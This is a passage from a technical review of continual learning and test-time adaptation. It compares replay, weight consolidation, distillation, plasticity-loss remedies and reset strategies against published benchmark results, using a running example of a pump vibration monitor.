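Suppose a pump monitor learns three seasons in turn, and engineers test it on every season so far after each one:

| After training on | Winter | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 90% | | |
| Spring | 92% | 96% | |
| Summer | 71% | 88% | 96% |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, 85%. The forgetting metric takes each earlier task's best previous accuracy and subtracts its final accuracy. Winter lost 92 − 71 = 21 points and spring lost 96 − 88 = 8, so forgetting is 14.5 points. If a(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, and there are T tasks, the formula is

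forgetting = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ [max a(i, j) − a(T, j)]

where the sum runs over tasks j before the last and the maximum over stages i before the last. A related measure, backward transfer, starts from the accuracy just after each task's own training. Here it is −13.5 points, because winter improved slightly during spring before it collapsed.

Neither the average score nor the forgetting metric is enough by itself. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) gives the example of a model that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one. Its average is the same as that of a rigid model that scores 100% on the old task and 0% on the new one. The forgetting metric distinguishes the two models, but it gives a perfect score to any model that never learns anything.

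Both measures can also miss the loss of a rare ability. Suppose the winter test has 1,000 recordings, ten of them from failing bearings. At first the monitor catches all ten and raises 20 false alarms, so its accuracy is 98.0%. After an update it raises only five false alarms but misses all ten failing bearings, and its accuracy is 98.5%. Average accuracy has gone up and measured forgetting is zero, even though the monitor can no longer detect the failures in the test. An owner has to score missed failures separately, as in the definition of safe adaptation.

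### Replay

Van de Ven and colleagues also compared methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. They froze the network's early layers and trained the later ones on ten classes at a time. The table gives final accuracy for the main families of methods.

| Method | Digits, pair known | Digits, even or odd | Digits, all ten | Photographs, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% | 7.7% |
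| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% | 8.2% |
| Distillation on new inputs | 99.6% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 25.6% |
| Replay, 100 examples per class | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 37.6% |
| Separate networks | 99.6% | – | – | – |
| All data at once | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 49.8% |

In replay, each training step uses a batch of new data and a batch of old examples stored in a buffer. The device adds the two errors and takes one gradient step on the sum. With 1,000 of the 60,000 training digits in its buffer, the network kept most of what it had learned, even in the hardest setting.

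The buffer for the digits takes 784 kB at one byte per pixel. The network has about 478,000 weights, so at 8 bits per weight it takes less memory than the buffer. The buffer for the photographs takes about 31 MB. Replay also roughly doubles the computation per step if the new and replayed batches are the same size. Van de Ven and colleagues are optimistic about this in their review chapter, because learning something new usually takes more training than keeping it, so a small amount of replay can be enough.

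How the device fills the buffer matters more for safety. A common rule, reservoir sampling, stores the nth reading with probability M/n, where M is the size of the buffer, and overwrites a random older entry. Every reading so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer. If one reading in 1,000 comes from a failing bearing and the buffer holds 100 readings, it has a 90% chance of containing none of the failure readings. A quota for each class avoids this if the device has the class labels.

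Replay also preserves answers that should change. After the pump moves to the sterile filling line, the buffer still holds "healthy" labels that are now outdated. Each training step moves the network back towards those labels until someone corrects or deletes them.

Some methods use the buffer to constrain each update. Averaged gradient episodic memory learns from new data only by stepping in directions that should not raise the error on a sample of old data. It scored 65.1% on all ten digits, compared with 88.8% for plain replay, although its constraint looks closer to a safety guarantee. The constraint applies to an estimate of the average error for one small step, so the error on old data can still grow large over many steps. Other methods train a second network to generate old examples, which worked well for digits (90.4%) but failed on photographs (9.7%).

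### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation stores no old data and discourages changes to important weights instead. While training on a new task, it adds a penalty to the error:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ is an estimate of that weight's importance and λ sets the overall strength. To get Fᵢ, the method runs old examples through the network and averages the squared gradient of the log-probability of the answer. Fᵢ is large when changing weight i strongly affects the old answers.

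Suppose two weights, w₁ and w₂, both equal 1 after training on the old task, with importances of 10 and 0.1. For the new task, they should add up to 3, and the error is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 3)². Plain gradient descent raises both weights by 0.5. The damage to the old task, calculated from the penalty formula with λ = 1, is then 1.26. Training with the penalty raises w₁ by only 0.009 and w₂ by 0.90. The sum reaches 2.91, close to the target, and the damage is 0.04, about a thirtieth of the damage without the penalty.

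The estimate of damage is accurate only near the old weights, and it treats each weight separately. If the old answer depends on w₁ − w₂, raising both weights equally causes no damage but still incurs a penalty. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount causes twice the estimated damage.

Importance is also an average over the old data. If failing bearings make up 1% of the recordings, a weight that matters only for them gets about 1% of the importance it would have if every recording showed a failure. The method therefore gives the least protection to abilities the device rarely uses, even critical ones.

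Elastic weight consolidation has to store the old value and the importance of every weight it trains. For the digit network, that takes 3.8 MB as 32-bit numbers, nearly five times the size of the replay buffer. A chip that trains only a small layer needs much less memory. The device also has to run through the old task's data once more when the task ends, so it needs a signal that the task has ended.

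The results in the table are poor wherever the network is not given the pair an image belongs to. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that this is because preserving the difference between 0 and 1 while learning the difference between 2 and 3 never teaches the network to tell 1 from 2. Replay lets the network compare 1 and 2 because both digits can appear in the same batch. Methods with a separate stored template or model for each class, such as prototypes, can compare them at inference. One of these methods scored 46.8% on the photographs, the closest of all to the score from training on everything at once.

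### Distillation from the old model

Distillation protects the network's outputs while letting the weights change freely. Before an update, the device copies the model. It runs the copy on the new inputs and trains the updated model to match both the copy's outputs and the new labels. Distillation needs memory for a second set of weights (about 478 kB for the digit network at 8 bits) and one extra inference per example. It doesn't need old recordings, so it suits a device that isn't allowed to keep its owner's data.

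Matching the old model's outputs on new inputs preserves an old ability only if those inputs draw on it. If a monitor sees only healthy pumps all summer, the old model labels nearly every recording "healthy", and matching those outputs does little to preserve its response to a worn bearing. Van de Ven and colleagues write in their review chapter that the method tends to work when the inputs of different tasks have similar structure, which fits its better results above on photographs than on digits. A version that matches outputs on 100 stored examples per class scored 77.4% on all ten digits, compared with 21.9% for matching on new inputs alone, so much of the protection came from the stored examples. That version took more computation than plain replay and, in that setting, was less accurate.

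### Reserving part of the network

The surest way to prevent forgetting is to give each task its own weights and freeze them after training. Learning a new task then can't change the old weights, so nothing is forgotten, whatever the new data look like. In the separate-networks test, the team divided the same total number of weights among the tasks, so each pair of digits had a network a quarter as wide.

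When the group was known, separate networks scored 76.8% on photographs, elastic weight consolidation 76.3% and replay 76.4%. The scores are practically tied, but separate networks are the simplest method and have no forgetting to manage. An owner whose pump runs in a few known modes could reasonably store one small model per mode instead of using the more complex methods.

Keeping a separate model for each mode only works if the device receives a signal identifying its current mode. If that signal is wrong, the device uses the wrong model, and inspecting the weights won't reveal the error. Adding modes eventually exhausts the memory, and no model benefits from what the others learn. Sharing one frozen feature extractor among the models saves memory, but its fixed features limit what the models can learn.

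### What a tidy stream leaves out

In the digit experiments, training on one pair of digits ends before training on the next begins, and the network never returns to an earlier pair. Each image has a correct label, and the network trains on it about 21 times. A pump monitor, by contrast, rarely gets labels, gets each reading only once unless it stores the data, and operates in winter conditions again every year.

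Some methods depend on clear boundaries between tasks. Elastic weight consolidation measures the importance of weights at these boundaries, and distillation copies the model there. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) presents Dark Experience Replay, which combines a buffer with distillation but needs no boundaries. The paper supplied boundaries to the rival methods that needed them. This kept the comparison fair, but a device would have to detect the boundaries itself, and if it missed one, it could protect weights that have already drifted.

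Researchers also study "task-free" streams, in which the mixture of tasks shifts gradually and old tasks can return. These streams are closer to field conditions, though most still draw on a fixed set of labelled tasks. Separate experiments test adaptation without labels. Short task sequences are another limitation, since five or ten tasks are too few to show a problem that develops over hundreds.

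### Networks that stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested whether a network can keep learning indefinitely. They made a sequence of tasks by pairing ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 small images for 250 passes, then tested it on 200 others. The tasks were equally hard on average, so falling scores meant that the network was getting worse at learning. The scores did not measure forgetting, because the network was never retested on old pairs.

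The network scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear model or worse, depending on the step size. Getting that far took about six million updates, which would take ten weeks on a device that updated once a second.

In another test, an 18-layer network learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time while still training on all the old classes, which is equivalent to replay with an unlimited buffer. It did better than a network trained from scratch on the same data up to 40 classes. With all 100 classes it was 5% less accurate, so replay does not prevent loss of plasticity.

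The team also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, using a learning algorithm popular in robotics. When the floor's friction changed every two million steps, the robot coped worse after each change. With constant friction it improved for about three million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed every attempt. The data it learned from had kept changing because its own behaviour changed. Even in a stable environment, then, leaving learning on may be unsafe for any machine that learns from the results of its actions.

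Many units in the failing networks had become dormant, meaning that their output was almost always zero. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, restarts a few of the least useful units. It scores each unit by a running average of

|output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit with output 0.2 and outgoing weights 0.1 and −0.3 contributes 0.08, while one with output 1.5 and outgoing weights 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 1.35. The algorithm gives the weaker unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect until training changes those outgoing weights. It then protects the unit from another restart for a set number of updates. In the CIFAR-100 test, the algorithm replaced about one unit per 200 updates in a layer of 512, which eliminated the loss of plasticity. Keeping the weights small also helped in many cases.

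The remedy needs little memory, only a score and an age for each unit. But its running average keeps 99% of the old value at each update, so an inactive unit's score halves in about 69 updates. A unit that responds only to failing bearings would fall to the bottom of the ranking if the bearings stayed healthy for a long time, and the algorithm might well erase it. Dohare and colleagues could not have seen this in their tests, because they either never retested old tasks or kept training on them. A device that uses the method should exempt such units from erasure or replay recordings of failures often enough to keep the units' scores up.

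### Rival explanations

Researchers do not agree on what causes loss of plasticity, or fully agree on how to define it. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some definitions concern the ability to reduce error on training data, while other work concerns performance on new data. It also describes a mechanism specific to reinforcement learning, in which the network's estimates of future reward diverge and damage its ability to learn.

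Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, identify two traps that gradient steps cannot escape. In the first, a unit saturates and its gradient vanishes. In the second, two units become clones with the same incoming and outgoing weights, so they receive the same gradient at every step and stay identical. This explains why adding randomness helps. The paper also finds that compressing features, which helps a network perform well on stable data, pushes it towards these traps.

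*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links the loss of a network's ability to learn to a fall in its effective learning rate. In networks that normalise their signals, only the direction of a unit's weights matters. A step of length 0.1 can turn a weight vector of length 1 by almost 6 degrees, but a vector of length 10 by only about 0.6 degrees. The network therefore learns more slowly as its weights grow, even though the nominal learning rate is unchanged. The paper finds that raising the effective rate again can restore much of the lost ability.

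*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) presents theory and experiments showing that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity. Chips that train a single linear layer on fixed features should therefore not lose it either.

The sharpest disagreement is over abrupt change. Liu and Mou (2026) argue in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that standard tests exaggerate the loss of plasticity because they switch tasks abruptly. In one test, they gave handwritten digits new random labels for each task. An unprotected network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When the labels changed in steps of 2%, its accuracy stayed close to 100% for most of the run. Other remedies were less dependable. A penalty on large weights worked for one type of image network and failed for another.

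This is encouraging for the pump, which wears gradually, but a new ventilation fan causes an abrupt change. Liu and Mou propose making abrupt changes more gradual by training first on mostly old data and then on a growing share of new data. The device must have kept the old data to do this, so it needs extra memory, as it does for replay.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, found that abrupt changes in training data speed up plasticity loss, the decline in a model's ability to learn, but are not necessary for it. They trained eight language models, with 5 million to 314 million weights outside the vocabulary table, on eight languages in rotation. At the end of each cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese, recorded how fast its error fell, and discarded the copy. Every model eventually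 learned Vietnamese more slowly than it had at its best. Three smaller models also declined when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. At least one declined more slowly on the mixture than in rotation. This model, with 27 million weights, fell below its starting level after 475 billion tokens (pieces of text) on the mixture, compared with 320 billion in rotation.

The decline begins later in larger models. According to the team's fitted curve, it starts after 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83 language blocks of 5 billion tokens each, where P is the number of weights, so a model twice the size can train on about 1.8 times as many blocks before it declines. The two smallest models declined from the first cycle. Networks on small chips are even smaller, though a sensor may never process nearly that much data. The decline was also small, often about one percent in the measure of learning speed.

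These experiments undermine any single explanation for the decline in learning. The 12-million-weight model declined the most, yet its share of dormant units did not grow after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-weight model, average weight size fell for 12 cycles even as its learning got worse. A device maker therefore can't rely on one internal warning sign. Testing a copy of the model on a held-out task, as the team did with Vietnamese, is more direct but needs a second copy of the weights and a spare set of labelled data.

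### Language models that change after release

Updating a large language model's weights on a few new facts is a severe test of forgetting, because the data are scarce and narrow.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a table of a million memory slots. Each token looks up only a few dozen slots per lookup head, so most of the table plays no part in any one answer. Restricting updates to the slots in use was not enough to prevent forgetting, since some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The team therefore scored each slot by

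(share of lookups in this batch) × log((B + 1)/(b + 1))

where B is the number of stored batches of general text and b is the number of those that used the slot. Suppose B is 1,000. A slot with 5% of the lookups that appeared in nine general batches scores 0.05 × log(1,001/10), or 0.23. A slot with 20% of the lookups that appeared in all 1,000 scores zero, and its contents stay fixed. The method then updates only the top 500 slots.

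The model was trained on 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, each in many paraphrases. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11% with the sparse method, 71% with low-rank adaptation, and 89% with updates to all weights. The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two, so its smaller drop was not due to learning less.

An 11% loss is a large improvement, but a device in service would keep learning past 1,000 facts. If each thousand facts removed 11% of the remaining score, about 31% of the original would be left after ten thousand. The loss might level off instead, which a longer run would show. The table also holds about a billion numbers, far too many for a microcontroller. Updating only the weights that other tasks rarely use might also work in smaller networks, but which weights count as "rarely used" depends on the background data the designer picked,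 so a safety behaviour absent from those data would not be protected.

Generated training text helps when data is scarce. In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, each expanded into many synthetic versions. With this more varied material, the two standard methods taught the model the new content as well as the sparse method did, but they still caused more forgetting. Generated text also carries a risk, because an error in the rewriting is repeated across many training examples.

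*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memory layers to models that were trained without them. It again reports fast learning with little forgetting, while updating all weights taught the models little and badly damaged their mathematical reasoning. A new way to choose slots improved retention when the new data gave only a weak signal. The best choice depended on the task, so a designer would have to pick a balance before knowing which tasks the device will face.

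Another approach gives different parts of a model different learning speeds. In Google's Titans design, a small memory module changes its weights whenever the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Google's later Nested Learning extends the idea to several speeds.

The pump monitor shows why learning at two speeds can help. Suppose it keeps two baselines, with η = 0.1 and η = 0.01, and sounds an alarm when they differ by more than 0.6 mm/s. Wear of 0.01 mm/s a day eventually separates them by 0.9 mm/s, and the alarm sounds after about 120 days. A new fan that adds 0.8 mm/s causes no alarm, because it separates them by at most 0.57 mm/s before the slow baseline catches up. However, a slightly stronger fan would trigger the alarm, and wear at half the rate would not.

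### How near a solution is

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published in January 2026, describes disagreement over how hard continual learning will be to achieve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution within 2026.

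Others doubted that continual learning mattered much. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, expected larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that models could transform the world even without continual learning. Both claims concern products that can look things up in long inputs and external databases, so they have little bearing on a battery-powered sensor, which has room for neither.

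Research since then supports a middle position. The April work on sparse memory suggests that a model can take in a modest batch of facts with tolerable drawbacks. The June results on plasticity suggest that size alone won't keep a model learning, although they don't affect Lambert's argument, which doesn't depend on changing the weights after release. *FIRE* (2026) reports that resetting all the weights worked in image tests but performed poorly when language models continued their training, because the loss of knowledge outweighed the benefit of recovered plasticity. Larger size may both help and hurt, since Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more, while the plasticity experiments show that they keep learning for longer.

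## Experiments on adapting without labels

The most direct evidence on unattended learning comes from test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model during use with only unlabelled inputs. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that change the normalisation layers, small added modules, the inputs or all the weights. The best-known methods change the normalisation layers, and researchers have tested them mainly on photographs. Theory rules out a label-free method that is safe in every case, so experiments can only show where adaptation tends to help and where it fails.

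### Re-estimating the averages

A batch-normalisation layer subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. A frozen model uses the means and standard deviations from its training data. The simplest kind of test-time adaptation recomputes them from a batch of recent inputs and changes nothing else.

Suppose a feature in the pump monitor averages 4 for healthy bearings, with a standard deviation of 1, and a worn bearing gives 7. After normalisation, healthy bearings score around 0 and worn ones around 3. If a loose sensor then adds 3 to every reading, a healthy bearing gives 7 and looks worn. The monitor recomputes the mean from recent readings, gets 7, and healthy bearings score around 0 again.

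But if the readings rose because the bearing is worn, the same correction hides the wear, just as resetting the vibration baseline would. In the image experiments, each batch usually mixes many classes, so its average changes mainly with lighting or noise. A monitor on a single pump may get batches of only one class, which makes the method much riskier there.

### Minimising entropy

Tent, which Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, re-estimates the averages and then takes a gradient step on the scales and shifts. In place of an error it minimises the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how unsure they are:

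H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the classes and p is the probability that the model gives each one. A prediction of 0.6 for one class and 0.4 for the other has an entropy of 0.673 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). A prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325.

With two classes, p depends on the difference z between their raw scores, and the slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z p(1 − p). For the 0.6 prediction, z is 0.405 and the slope is −0.097. A step of size 1 directly on z raises z to 0.503, raises the prediction to 0.623 and lowers the entropy to 0.663. This calculation does not use the correct label, so the step improves the model if the first class is right, but lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.4 to 0.377 if the second is right.

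Tent therefore works when most predictions are already right, or when the changes that sharpen the right ones also correct the wrong ones. A fairly confident mistake changes the model more than a less confident one, because the slope is steepest at a probability of about 0.82, where it is more than twice as steep as at 0.6.

A model can also reach zero entropy by giving the same answer to every input. A pump monitor that outputs "healthy" with a probability of 1 for every reading has the lowest possible entropy but misses every failure. After many updates, models can drift towards this state and predict only a few classes, whatever the input.

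### Collapse over long streams

Early tests of these methods usually adapted a model to one kind of corruption, then restored the original weights before testing the next. Such tests provide little evidence about a device that adapts for years. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a longer test built from ImageNet photographs. Each image has two corruptions, such as snow and blur, and one gets stronger as the other fades. The team first ran an unadapted network on 463 million corrupted images to find mixtures of equal difficulty, so that a fall in accuracy during the test would come from the adaptation, not from harder images.

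The experiments used 27 streams, with three levels of difficulty, three speeds of change and three orders of corruptions. Each stream has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual benchmark and enough for about 117,000 updates in batches of 64. A method counted as collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the same network without adaptation.

Several of the methods they compared were designed to be more stable than Tent. ETA skips inputs whose predictions are very uncertain or too similar to earlier ones. EATA also penalizes changes to important weights, as elastic weight consolidation does. CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. The team's own method, RDumb, is ETA with a full reset to the original weights every 1,000 steps. The table gives average accuracy for a standard 50-layer network.

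| Method | Usual benchmark | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Re-estimated averages only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

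On the usual benchmark, ETA was the best of the earlier methods and showed no sign of failing. On the medium streams it averaged 1.1%, far below the network that never adapted. EATA was stable on this network, but on a vision transformer (a different type of image network) it scored 38.5% on the medium streams, compared with 42.0% without adaptation. RDumb also did worse than no adaptation once, when it scored 8.0% on the hard streams with another transformer that scored 9.3% unadapted. So every method in the comparison that took gradient steps did worse than no adaptation in at least one setting. Re-estimating only the averages never did worse than no adaptation in these tests, though it gained less.

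Resets work because the model adapts quickly and degrades slowly. In a separate test on single corruptions, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, then fell more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy on held-out corruptions was similar with resets every 1,000 steps (46.7%) and every 2,000 steps (46.4%), but lower with resets every 125 steps (42.1%).

Press and colleagues also reproduced the collapse in a model with only two inputs, where one direction in the data separates the classes and another contains mostly noise. Adaptation could rescale each input. Entropy fell with both moderate and stronger noise. Accuracy rose and stayed high with moderate noise, but with stronger noise it rose at first and then fell, because giving more weight to the noise produced larger scores and therefore more confident predictions.

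### When to reset, and how much

A fixed schedule resets a model whether or not it is failing. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only when the predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. They measure this concentration by averaging the raw scores over a batch, converting the averages into probabilities and taking the negative of their entropy.

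Suppose there are two classes and every prediction favours its class by a score difference of 2. If half the batch goes to each class, the average scores are equal, both probabilities are 0.5, and the concentration is −0.69. If the whole batch goes to one class, the concentration rises to −0.37. The method resets when a batch's concentration is higher than the running average of past values. After a reset, the running average starts from a deliberately high value, so another reset can't happen until the average has fallen to a normal level.

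The size of the excess determines what fraction of the layers to reset. Resetting starts from the output because earlier research found that wrong labels corrupt the last layers first. If the formula gives one half in a 15-layer network, the last eight layers go back to their original weights. A penalty then pulls the weights that mattered most in earlier conditions towards the average values they had before the resets. This pull is stronger when the adapted model often disagrees with the original one.

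The team tested the method on the long streams from *RDumb*, combined with several existing methods. One of these, ROID, continually blends the adapted weights with the original ones. On the hard streams, ROID's accuracy was 12.5% alone, 15.4% with resets every 1,000 steps and 22.2% with the new method. On the easy streams, the figures were 49.9%, 49.7% and 51.4%. The paper reports a 44% gain on the hard streams, which is the relative improvement over ROID with resets; the absolute gain is 6.8 percentage points. Even with the new method, the model is wrong on nearly four in five images in the hard streams, which makes it useless for most purposes, and these streams are a better test of stability than of practical value.

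Varying the time between resets and resetting only some of the adapted weights both improved the score. In a smaller test averaged over the three levels, the full method scored 38.3%. The score fell to 35.9% with resets every 20,000 steps, and to 35.4% when each reset covered all the adapted weights. The full method took 0.200 seconds per batch, compared with 0.125 for ROID with periodic resets.

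### What a reset throws away

A reset removes accumulated errors, but also everything useful the model has learned since it left the factory. Lim and colleagues measured this loss for RDumb on the hard streams by comparing accuracy on the ten batches before each reset with accuracy on the ten after it. About 60% of resets raised accuracy, by an average of 4.3 points, and about 40% lowered it, by an average of 11.6 points. The average immediate effect was a loss of about 2 points, even though the resets prevented collapse. When a reset lowered accuracy, recovery took 214 batches on average. When a partial reset lowered accuracy, the loss was 2.5 points and recovery took 32 batches.

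The loss is more serious when old conditions return. In another test, the team repeated four severe corruptions 20 times. ROID with periodic resets barely improved, scoring 35.6% in the first round and 35.8% in the last. With the adaptive, partial resets, it improved from 35.7% to 43.0%. A device that operates through the same seasons every year has a similar problem, and would do better to store one set of adapted normalisation values per season than to relearn them after each reset. Each set would take only about 0.2 MB for the 50-layer network, where adaptation changes about 53,000 of the 25.5 million weights, stored as 32-bit numbers.

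The intervals also suit cameras better than slow sensors. A pump monitor that takes one reading an hour needs almost three days to fill a batch of 64, and 214 batches would take about a year and a half.

The main safety advantage of a full reset is that it restores weights that engineers have already tested. But it does not limit what the model does between resets. If a sensor has changed permanently, the restored model is wrong again after each reset.

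### A study that found no collapse

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, report more favourable results. They used CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. For each of the 75 combinations, they adapted a fresh copy of the network on 10,000 images in batches of 200 and compared it with the unadapted network on the same images.

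Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 81.4% at the highest severity and from 86.9% to 90.9% at the lowest. Re-estimating the averages without any gradient steps raised accuracy by 12.2 points, which accounts for about nine-tenths of Tent's gain. The team's version of EATA differed from this simpler method by only 0.09 points on average, apparently because its safeguards blocked nearly all of the learning.

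Tent was worse than no adaptation in 6 of the 75 combinations, and the other two methods were worse in 7. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the original network was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, such as 1.1 points for Tent on the mildest change in brightness.

Small losses can outweigh large gains if mild conditions are much more common. Suppose a camera spends part of its time in the mildest brightness change, where Tent loses 1.14 points, and the rest under the most severe corruptions, where Tent gains 24.9 points. Adaptation raises the camera's average accuracy only if it spends more than about 4% of its time under the severe corruptions. A benchmark that gives all 75 combinations equal weight therefore probably overstates the benefit of adapting continuously.

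The team also tested the three methods on a continuous stream of 256 batches, applying six severe corruptions in turn without resets. None collapsed. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent's accuracy on it was 76.4%, up from 74.4% the first time.

### Whether the results conflict

The most obvious difference from *RDumb* is the length of the stream. Guha Majumdar and Saha used 256 updates, about 0.2% of the 117,000 in *RDumb*, and their stream ends soon after the point where ETA peaked on ImageNet corruptions. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different batch sizes and step rules. Guha Majumdar and Saha limit their conclusion to the length they tested.

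Run length is only part of the explanation, however. Press and colleagues also ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 100 million images, and it did not collapse there either. The two teams therefore agree about this dataset but disagree about how far a result on small pictures in ten classes extends to other data.

Starting accuracy may matter, because making predictions more confident should do less damage when most of them are right. The unadapted network was right on 56% of the most severely corrupted CIFAR-10-C images and only 18% of the comparable ImageNet images. But being right most of the time can't be enough, because Lim and colleagues tested a vision transformer that started with 54.9% accuracy on the easy long streams, and ETA still reduced it to 45.1%.

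Having few classes does not reliably prevent collapse either. On a dataset with 109 classes, about a tenth as many as ImageNet, several methods got worse as the same four types of image kept returning. ETA's accuracy fell from 41.2% to 34.2% over 20 rounds. Lim and colleagues suggest that having fewer classes may have caused collapse to happen earlier, the opposite of what one would expect from the CIFAR-10-C results.

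The kind of change does not explain why the results differ either. The 256-batch stream switches abruptly between corruptions, but so does the usual ImageNet benchmark, on which Tent did collapse. Differences in code can also change the result. On the hard long streams, with the same type of network, the unadapted network scored between 1.3% and 1.5%. EATA remained stable at 8.7% in the tests by Press and colleagues but collapsed to 0.8% in those by Lim and colleagues. Press and colleagues had changed how the method measures the importance of weights, because the official code used clean images that a deployed model would not have.

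A manufacturer can't safely infer from any of these results that its own device will be stable. It would need to test the exact method, network and kind of data for at least as many updates as the device will make between resets.

### Adaptation that comes too late

All these tests hold back the next batch until the model finishes adapting, but a camera on a moving robot keeps producing images. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) measured what happens when adaptation takes time away from classifying images. It tested nine methods on 15 severe ImageNet corruptions, using a 50-layer network on a desktop graphics processor that takes 38.7 milliseconds to classify a batch of 64 images.

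In the first scenario, batches arrive at fixed intervals, and the device can hold only one while it is busy and loses any others. The score is the share of batches it processes multiplied by its accuracy on them. At full load, a batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time for learning. At quarter load, one arrives every 159.6 milliseconds.

| Method | Time per batch | Accuracy, no time limit | Score, full load | Score, quarter load |
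|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Re-estimated averages only | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 30.8% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 16.6% | 42.9% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 48.4% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% | 11.5% | 48.9% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 44.1% | 7.8% | 35.5% |

CMF, which filters its inputs and pulls the weights back towards the original ones, had the best average accuracy without a time limit. At full load it processed only a quarter of the batches and was less accurate than the unadapted network. ETA was right on 45.6% of the images it processed but missed 59% of the batches, so it would have needed 75.1% accuracy on the batches it did process to match the simple re-estimation of averages. At quarter load the ranking was almost the same as without a time limit.

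The second scenario reduces the value of a late answer gradually. If an answer comes d milliseconds later than it would without adaptation, its value is multiplied by

1 / (1 + d/(T − 39.9))

where T is the response time at which half the value is lost. With T at 50 milliseconds, Tent's delay of about 57 milliseconds leaves 15% of the value. With T at one second, it leaves 94%.

Across the 240 combinations of corruption and time limit, CMF came first in only 29, while ETA, which was never the best without a time limit, came first in 103. The ranking also changed with the hardware, because gradient steps are relatively slower on a small computer such as a Raspberry Pi. A ranking measured on a graphics processor is therefore weak evidence of how the methods would rank on a microcontroller.

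Nearly all of the extra time comes after the prediction, when the device computes the gradient. The prediction takes only about a millisecond longer. A monitor that takes one reading an hour can easily learn between readings, so *Tempora* matters mostly for robots, drones and video.

In its third scenario, which applies more widely, the device has a fixed total time to adapt and then freezes its weights. With one second per corruption, most of the gradient methods stopped within the first 20 batches or so, and five of the six then scored 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. The team traced this mainly to the normalisation layers, where these methods had replaced the training averages with new running averages that were still poor after so few batches. The sixth method, SHOT-IM, kept the training averages and scored 32.2% after freezing. With eight seconds, ETA reached 46.9%.

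If a battery runs low or an engineer switches learning off halfway through an update, the frozen model can be far worse than either the original or the fully adapted one. To be able to undo the update, a device has to keep the old averages as well as the old weights.

### Warning signs without labels

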